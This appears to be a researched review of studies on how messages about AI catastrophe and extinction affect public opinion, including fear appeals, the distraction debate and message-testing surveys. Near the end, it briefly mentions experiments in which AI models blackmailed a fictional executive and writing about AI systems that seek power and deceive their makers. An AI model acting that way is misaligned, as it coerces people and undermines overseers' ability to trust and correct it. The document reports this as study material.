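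The hardest point to convey is probably that ordinary people can help reduce the risk. In Coleman and colleagues' studies, 92 percent of Americans in one sample thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But when another sample rated how much different groups could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and ordinary citizens only 3.0. People seem to believe that a solution is possible but that they can do little to bring it about themselves.

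### How well fear appeals work

The largest review of this research, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), supports part of Witte's model. It combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants and compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message moved further in its direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

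Messages worked better if they included a statement about efficacy, stressed both how severe the threat was and how likely it was to affect the listener, or recommended something people had to do only once. But messages without an efficacy statement didn't backfire on average, contrary to the strongest version of the theory. In studies that compared several levels of fear, very frightening messages did not do worse than moderately frightening ones.

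Individual experiments varied much more than the average suggests. In one of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, an anti-smoking message had no effect when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (d = 0.81). Another study tested messages about HIV in Namibia, where people were already very frightened of the disease. The effects were −0.20 without an efficacy message and 0.08 with one, but the groups were too small to distinguish either effect from zero. The Namibian study may be the closest parallel to AI, since frightening people who are already concerned may achieve little.

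Most of these experiments dealt with personal health and safety, which limits how much they show about AI. Smokers can protect themselves by quitting, but nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe alone. Political action on AI will help only if many people take part, so it is harder to convince each person that acting will work.

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals in health. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued that such appeals work only in rare cases. Part of the disagreement is about which studies to count. An earlier review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, and found that a stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Far fewer experiments met that standard, but they tested Witte's model more directly.

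Little is known about how fear appeals affect vaccination behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that they generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one study had measured behavior, and adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Frightening messages can also increase false beliefs. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased the belief that vaccines cause autism.

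### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, because it also threatens everyone and requires collective action. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the consequences of climate change in "doom and gloom" terms to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

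The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do pages of a tedious number-checking task, each of which triggered a donation to plant real trees, up to eight in total.

The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1 percent, the most of the 11, and it worked even on people who generally doubted climate change. But it appeared to reduce tree planting, and it lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate (below about 65 on a 100-point scale). A campaign that measured only sharing would have missed these drawbacks.

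The drop in tree planting is hard to interpret. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and participants may have wanted to finish the survey. After adjusting for time, the researchers still found some negative effects. They suggest that people who had just read about an overwhelming problem may have felt that planting a few trees was pointless. That would fit the idea that fear without efficacy leads to inaction, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

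No approach did well on every measure. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future increased policy support the most, by 2.6 percent, but appeared to reduce tree planting. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives increased belief the most, by 2.3 percent.

The result for doubters may matter more for AI than for climate change. Average belief in climate change was about 86 on the 100-point scale, so most participants were well above the range in which gloomy messages reduced policy support. Opinions about AI catastrophe are less settled, so a gloomy message might reduce policy support among a larger share of the audience, though nobody has run a comparable test on AI.

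### Fear and hope in messages about AI

One smaller experiment did vary the emotional tone of messages about AI. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first covered only the risks, the second emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

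Participants then rated AI risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated the likelihood of disasters within 5 and 10 years. They also said whether they would support a federal agency for AI, like the one that approves drugs, and a six-month pause on some AI development. Finally, they said whether they planned to look up more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months.

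| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference among them |
| Support for a pause | The fear article had the largest effect |
| Seeking information and talking about the risks | Small increases after the fear and hope articles |

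The fear article had its clearest effect at the ends of the risk scale. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9 percent of them called it extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But readers also found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

Support for a federal agency was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three articles could easily be due to chance. Roniger's analysis also suggests that the hope article did not work by making readers feel hopeful. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hope article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by being more credible and by convincing readers that regulation would work. This fits Witte's model, in which a threat is more persuasive if the proposed response seems effective.

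By contrast, fear increased support for a pause and hope reduced it, perhaps because people who have just read that researchers are making good progress on safety see less reason to stop. Hope that regulation will work still helps the case for regulation, so the best emotional tone may depend on the policy a campaign wants.

Roniger urged readers to interpret the results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose among statistical methods. Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. A commenter from Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that, because the study used only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The explanations based on fear and credibility are weaker still,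 because the experiment assigned people to articles, not to emotions. It also measured only what people said they would do.

### Seismic's three reasons to avoid extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organizations, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction are badly suited to mobilizing the public. In their own test of 18 messages, existential risk came last of six themes. They give three psychological reasons to expect this: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

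Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a typical experiment, people write about their own death or a neutral topic and then rate someone who has criticized their country. A review of 277 experiments by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) found a moderate effect. But in *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues tried to replicate a classic 1994 experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that an effect appears if the analysis leaves out laboratories with too few participants. The theory is therefore a weak basis for confident predictions about how people will respond to AI messages.

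More direct evidence comes from Tannenbaum and colleagues' review of fear appeals, 89 of which explicitly mentioned death. They tested three predictions from terror management theory about when mentioning death would make an appeal more or less effective, and found support for none of them.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against their first reason, that people avoid thinking about death. They recommend talking about harm to children, and note that the public searched intensely for news about teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, which is also news about death. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success. They say its audience still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but that addresses only the lack of personal experience, not why viewers didn't avoid a film about death.

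The second reason has better evidence, since many experiments have found that people underestimate exponential growth. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years, but someone who expected the same absolute increase every 4.7 months would predict less than a 9-fold rise. That person might dismiss a warning about the near future as absurd.

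However, this mistake is about the speed of AI progress, so it should also weaken warnings about rapid job losses. It is less relevant to warnings about what criminals could do with existing models. Coleman and colleagues found that the public's median estimate of extinction risk was close to the specialists', whereas people should think extinction very unlikely if this mistake were the main obstacle.

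The third reason is the most convincing, although the "self-reference effect" that Trippenbach and colleagues cite for it is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but that doesn't prove they will act on it. Better support comes from Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that messages work better when they stress the listener's own risk. Extinction would affect every listener, but a listener may accept this in theory and still be unable to imagine how it would happen. Films like *The Terminator* offer a picture, but Trippenbach and colleagues warn that they also make the danger seem like fiction.

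They don't list low efficacy as a reason, though it could explain the same result. A parent can restrict a child's use of a chatbot, and a worker can join a union or learn a new skill, but a person who hears that AI might kill everyone may not see anything they can do about it. If that is the problem, an extinction message should work better when it includes a credible, specific request.

If the obstacle is that people feel no personal connection to the risk, a campaign could keep its focus on large-scale disasters, rather than switch to present harms, and describe one through its effects on a single person, such as a patient whose local hospital has lost power in a cyberattack. The availability heuristic should also help such a message, since most people have lived through a power cut and a pandemic.

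## Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction, even if people believe them, draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Experiments on individuals give it little support. It is harder to test whether governments, funders and newspapers get distracted, and the evidence on them is weaker.

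### What the critics claim

The argument became prominent in 2023, after hundreds of executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price, *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the editors gave two main reasons. They argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

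Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They wrote that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that neither regulators nor the public should be misled by them. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her calling the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

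These critics make two claims. One is that people who read about extinction will then care less about biased software. The other is that legislators, foundations and editors will give present harms less time, money and space. Voters can worry about two things at once, but a committee can hear only so many bills in a session, so a legislature could neglect housing discrimination even if every voter still worried about it.

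### Three experiments on individuals

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not decide afterwards which result to treat as the test. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June.

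In each study, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone and political slant would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Study 1 asked about "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then decided that this question might mix up two things, so Study 2 asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

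If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about existential threats should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of the existential headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
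| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. The adjusted value accounts for the number of tests. The team had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four P values would probably fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect.

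The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause an existential disaster. If anything, they also made present harms seem a little more plausible. Six of the seven effects on belief in present harms were positive, though only the one in Study 1 remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The drop was 0.42 points, which just misses the significance cutoff after adjustment. The same people rated those harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, so it isn't clear that they cared less overall. Study 3 found a small effect in the opposite direction.

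That failure to replicate is fairly convincing but not conclusive. The 95 percent interval for the effect in Study 3, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. This rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2, but not a drop of a tenth of a point. Study 3 also differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and in asking people to rate every statement in each category instead of one. There could be a small distraction effect, or one specific to Britain, but the studies give little reason to expect a large one.

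### What the experiments leave open

In Study 3, people rated present harms above existential risks on both capability and likelihood. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, describes this as greater worry, but none of the three questions measured worry. The two kinds of risk scored about the same on impact, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps people had already rated harms such as job losses near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate extinction higher.

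Participants could also rate both risks a 9, whereas most of the fear about distraction concerns situations where people have to choose between them. The first two studies did ask people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real trade-off, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the hypothesis on the ratings. In polls, few of the people who expect extinction make AI a priority, so priorities could change without the ratings changing, or the reverse.

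The comparison with the control group has a similar limit. Critics complain that stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms such as wrongful arrests. The control group read no story, so comparing it with the group that read about extinction shows what extinction headlines add, but not what readers lose when those headlines replace others. Testing the critics' complaint requires comparing the people who read about extinction with the people who read about present harms.

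Participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from years of coverage. They all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the last study took place in June 2024, more than two years before the warnings of September 2026. The experiments also didn't include a group that read about a large disaster humanity would survive, such as an AI-assisted epidemic. Such a warning might affect concern about present harms differently, since it falls between the two kinds that Hoes and Gilardi compared.

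Hoes said in the press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The evidence supports about that much, which still counts against the popular argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by admitting he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the claim about institutions had failed too, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

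### Newspapers

Whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms is still disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on agenda-setting, funding and regulation an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

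The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who blame technology leaders for monopolizing the debate and reporters for inviting their predictions. If the ethicists are right, extinction should take up a lot of the press coverage of AI.

Talk of extinction made up a small share of news coverage of AI's harms between January 2022 and October 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported at least one negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6 percent covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, 32.9 percent covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.2 percent covered existential risks. Environmental damage, which is a present harm,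 got less coverage than existential risks, at 1.9 percent.

These figures are approximate. The team used the language model GPT-4o to sort the articles, and its overall agreement with human coders was a mediocre 0.60 out of 1. Most paywalled articles were also missing. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a related study by the same team, covered six countries and scored 0.90, but had no separate category for extinction. Its leading topics were socioeconomic and environmental harms and malicious use. It also found that when American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were unreliable or had weak safeguards.

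The low share makes it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news. It doesn't disprove distraction, because nobody knows what editors would have printed in place of the extinction stories. An average over almost three years can also hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction did dominate, and counting articles gives a front-page interview the same weight as a short item on page 20.

### Legislators and funders

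Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional claim in steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, the team asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk was causing it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

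The argument can fail at its second step, as the example of investment shows. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that growth, and it would also explain the rise in talk about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such talk has drawn legislation away from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

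For evidence on public interest and funding, they cite an analysis from late 2023 that compared the months before and after extinction reached the headlines. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the industry's best-known critics held steady or rose. The clearest exception was in a statistical model, where searches for copyright fell slightly when searches for existential risk rose, although copyright searches still grew over the period. The model assumed that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which is a strong assumption for a year as eventful as 2023.

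Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute where Hanna works. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, though, so these awards may reflect priorities from before the extinction headlines.

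The same analysis found one piece of evidence for the critics. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reasoning, and compare the summit to climate conferences that discuss warming rather than local air pollution. This is a reasonable defense of one summit, but present harms will be neglected if organizers keep making this choice and nobody holds meetings about those harms.

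I would put the case against institutional distraction at somewhat better than even, but it is thinner than it looks.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and his team's account of searches and funding rests on that single earlier analysis. Interest in AI generally also rose sharply in 2023, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the best example of a policy that served both camps. But both camps lost when he did, which is not what one would expect if they were mainly competing with each other.

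Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might spend a safety budget on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might think that work does nothing about the main danger.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics go further and say that companies want the distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. As evidence mounted in the 1950s that cigarettes were harmful, tobacco companies cast doubt on it and called for more research. He argues that AI executives have done something new by advertising a far greater future harm, which makes documented problems seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what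 they have built.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but he says none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement about extinction in a speech and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

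This order of events fits his explanation, but it also fits others. Companies can lobby against a law without mentioning extinction, by complaining about its cost or warning that foreign rivals will benefit. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plot. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Warning of extinction would also be a risky way for AI companies to avoid regulation, because telling legislators that a product might kill everyone gives them a strong reason to restrict it. That is presumably why tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk partly because it might burden California's AI companies. But a year later he signed SB 53, and New York passed the RAISE Act, so concern about catastrophe has now led to two laws that bind the largest developers.

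A weaker version of the criticism still holds. Both laws cover only a few companies and only large-scale incidents, so neither helps a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program. Talk of catastrophe may therefore influence which rules legislators write, even if it doesn't reduce the number of rules, and a company that sells hiring software might well prefer rules of this kind.

A company's motive for warning about a risk doesn't show whether the risk is real. Bender may be right that frightening claims make a product seem powerful, but a company can also profit from a true warning. Many of the people who signed the extinction statement were academics with no product to sell.

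### When an unlikely disaster deserves attention

Calling extinction risk a distraction implies that it doesn't deserve attention. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, disputes this in the essay that quotes *Nature*'s editorial. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it.

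Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter standard of roughly one in 10 million, based on commercial aviation. Even that risk would mean an expected toll of 800 deaths in a population of eight billion. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of outcomes such as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence, and 5 percent of eight billion is 400 million.

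Price concludes that the two sides carry different burdens of proof. Someone who wants the public to consider the risk only needs to show that it isn't negligible, but someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain that it is. He compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain.

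One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that the principle needs a filter and proposes listening to people with relevant expertise. He adds that the objection has little force here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Hanna and Bender would reject those probabilities. They describe language models as enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason. If they are right, an expert's 5 percent is just a guess about a fantasy. But their description is less convincing now that models have completed simulated attacks on company networks. That ability is still far from what it would take to end humanity, but it is no longer fair to call every large-scale danger "imaginary".

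The more serious weakness in the argument concerns the harm a false alarm could do. A low bar makes sense if taking a risk seriously does little harm, as postponing a shuttle launch would have. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of extinction was harmful because it could encourage an arms race and weaken regulation. If they were right, a false alarm and a missed risk could both be disastrous, and the burden of proof would be less one-sided than Price suggests. The principle also covers only when to start taking a risk seriously, not how much attention, funding or press coverage it should get.

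In practice, people may not have to choose so sharply between preventing extinction and reducing present harms. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction, and anyone who expects a catastrophe to build up from smaller harms has even more reason to think so. Measures such as independent audits serve both goals best, because auditors can check the same model for bias and dangerous abilities. Halting the development of more powerful systems would do the least for present harms, because it wouldn't change the hiring programs and face-recognition cameras already in use.

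## Which messages about AI risk move people most?

Americans choosing among short messages about AI tend to prefer warnings about jobs and children to warnings about human extinction. But people who spend longer with a warning about the gravest dangers often end up with a more negative view of AI. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Some asked which message people found most compelling, or whether they agreed with it, while others measured how much people's opinions changed after reading or listening. None recorded whether anyone then signed a petition or called a legislator.

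### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, ran the most direct comparison of themes. They argue that extinction warnings are badly suited to mobilizing the public. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

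People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, avoids this by making people choose between messages. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and respondents picked the ones they found most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times across the sample.

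A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages:

| Message | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 20 | +0.10 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
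| D | 100 | 10 | 40 | −0.30 |

The scores always add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst, so some message has to score below zero even if all four are excellent. If 5 percent of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, and A, B, C and D raised this to 20, 18, 16 and 14 percent, D would still come last, although it nearly triples the number of signatures. The table could also look the same if none of the four messages persuaded anyone to sign. A low MaxDiff score therefore means that a message was less compelling than the others on the list, not that it had no effect or put people off.

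### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall.

The order varied somewhat among groups. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

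Each theme was shown more than 10,000 times, so chance differences in who took the survey are a fairly small problem. The bigger problem is that each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could greatly lower its average. This happened to mental health, which included the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Different wording might also have raised the score for existential risk, or lowered it. The team had argued that extinction messages would fail, so it would be useful to repeat the test with extinction messages written by someone who expects them to succeed.

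Even a reliable ranking would show only what people think would make them act, and they may be wrong. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Someone could therefore find a message about jobs the most compelling and respond by taking a course instead of calling a senator.

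The average respondent may also be the wrong target, since a campaign depends on the minority who take part in politics. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Seismic looked for groups who were worried about AI and likely to act. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, worried mainly about their own jobs and finances. Another, the World Guardians, felt their jobs were less at risk and worried more about society, including the use of AI to make decisions in warfare (57 percent) and politics (54 percent). The message test had different respondents, so we can't tell from it whether World Guardians would also put jobs first.

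Trippenbach and colleagues looked at one kind of behavior, worldwide Google searches, between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after using a chatbot. This suggests that a death can make people think about regulation in a way that a statement by experts did not. It is weak evidence about messages, though, because it compares a tragedy and the lawsuit that followed with a short statement on a website.

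### Agreement is an easier test

Some researchers call a message compelling if many people agree with it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of American voters on statements by well-known people with strong opinions on AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI is working against the working man and installing a rich and powerful elite. By contrast, 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created, and 31 percent disagreed.

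People may agree with a statement because they have believed it for years, so a popular statement may not have changed anyone's mind. It may still help a campaign gather people who already agree.

How a message is constructed may matter as well as its theme. For *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, respondents rated in real time how persuasive five policy messages were. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice those people were making, what was at stake and what should be done about it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than tactics, but that messages about jobs and children did better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus or told an emotional story.

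### What a "doomsday" packet changed

To find out whether a message changes opinions, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who didn't, or compare the same people before and after. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons. Their main question was whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes how people see it.

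Between January and May 2026, researchers recruited Americans without a computer science background and randomly assigned them to read one of five packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. Two packets explained language models, and two explained recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. In each pair, one packet used human-like wording and the other covered the same facts in more mechanical language.

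The fifth packet, labelled "doomsday", tested whether reading could change opinions at all in one session. It contained excerpts from Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. It covered AI systems that seek power and deceive their makers, as well as lost jobs, false information and killer robots. It included warnings about threats to humanity but did not use the word "extinction".

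Participants answered questions before and after reading. The team excluded anyone who failed a reading test, leaving 815 people, of whom 97 had read the doomsday packet. The table shows how much average answers changed on three five-point scales. A few people answered "unsure" to some questions, and the averages leave them out.

| Packet | Readers | How positive AI's impact on society is | How much safety testing can achieve | Agreement that humans may lose control |
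|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, mechanical wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data: that reading the packet changed the average answer, and that it didn't. They counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence of a change, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one-third and 3 as inconclusive. For people who read the doomsday packet, the factor was 147,324 for AI's impact on society and 37 for safety testing. A large factor means strong evidence of a change, not necessarily a large change. A drop of 0.40 on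 a five-point scale is noticeable but far from a reversal of opinion.

The factor for loss of control was 0.68, so the team called that result inconclusive. Average agreement fell in every group, but the statements people rated had also become more extreme. Beforehand they were fairly mild, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI, while afterwards they included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. Agreement fell least among doomsday readers, who had read eight pages about AI escaping control.

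It is therefore fairer to compare readers of the doomsday packet with readers of the other packets. Relative to the other packets, the doomsday packet raised concern about losing control by 0.15 to 0.61 points. The team did not test these differences, and the smallest could easily be chance, but the packet probably had some effect. The same comparison strengthens the other two results, because readers of the other packets became slightly more positive about AI's impact and about testing. Relative to them, the doomsday packet lowered both ratings by about half a point.

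There was moderate evidence that the packet did not change people's overall views on AI replacing human workers, even though Hinton warned about jobs in one of the articles. It also had little or no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers when AI caused harm. A frightening text can evidently make people more pessimistic about AI without changing whom they blame, which matters if a campaign wants them to support a law aimed at developers.

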